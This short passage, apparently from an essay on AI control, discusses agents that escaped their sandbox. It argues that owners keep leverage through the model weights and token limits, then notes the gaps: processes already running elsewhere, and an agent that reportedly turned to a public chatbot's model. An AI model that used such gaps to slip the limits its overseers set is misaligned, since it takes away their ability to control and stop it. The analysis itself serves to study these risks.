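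The owner also keeps control of some resources after an agent escapes. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* points out that OpenAI's agents reached the internet while their parameters stayed on OpenAI's computers. Somebody could have found those computers and switched them off. A token limit enforced on them still applies to an agent that has left its sandbox, because the agent needs the model for each new decision. The limit doesn't restrict programs already running elsewhere, or an agent that starts using someone else's model, as one did in September when it queried a public chatbot.
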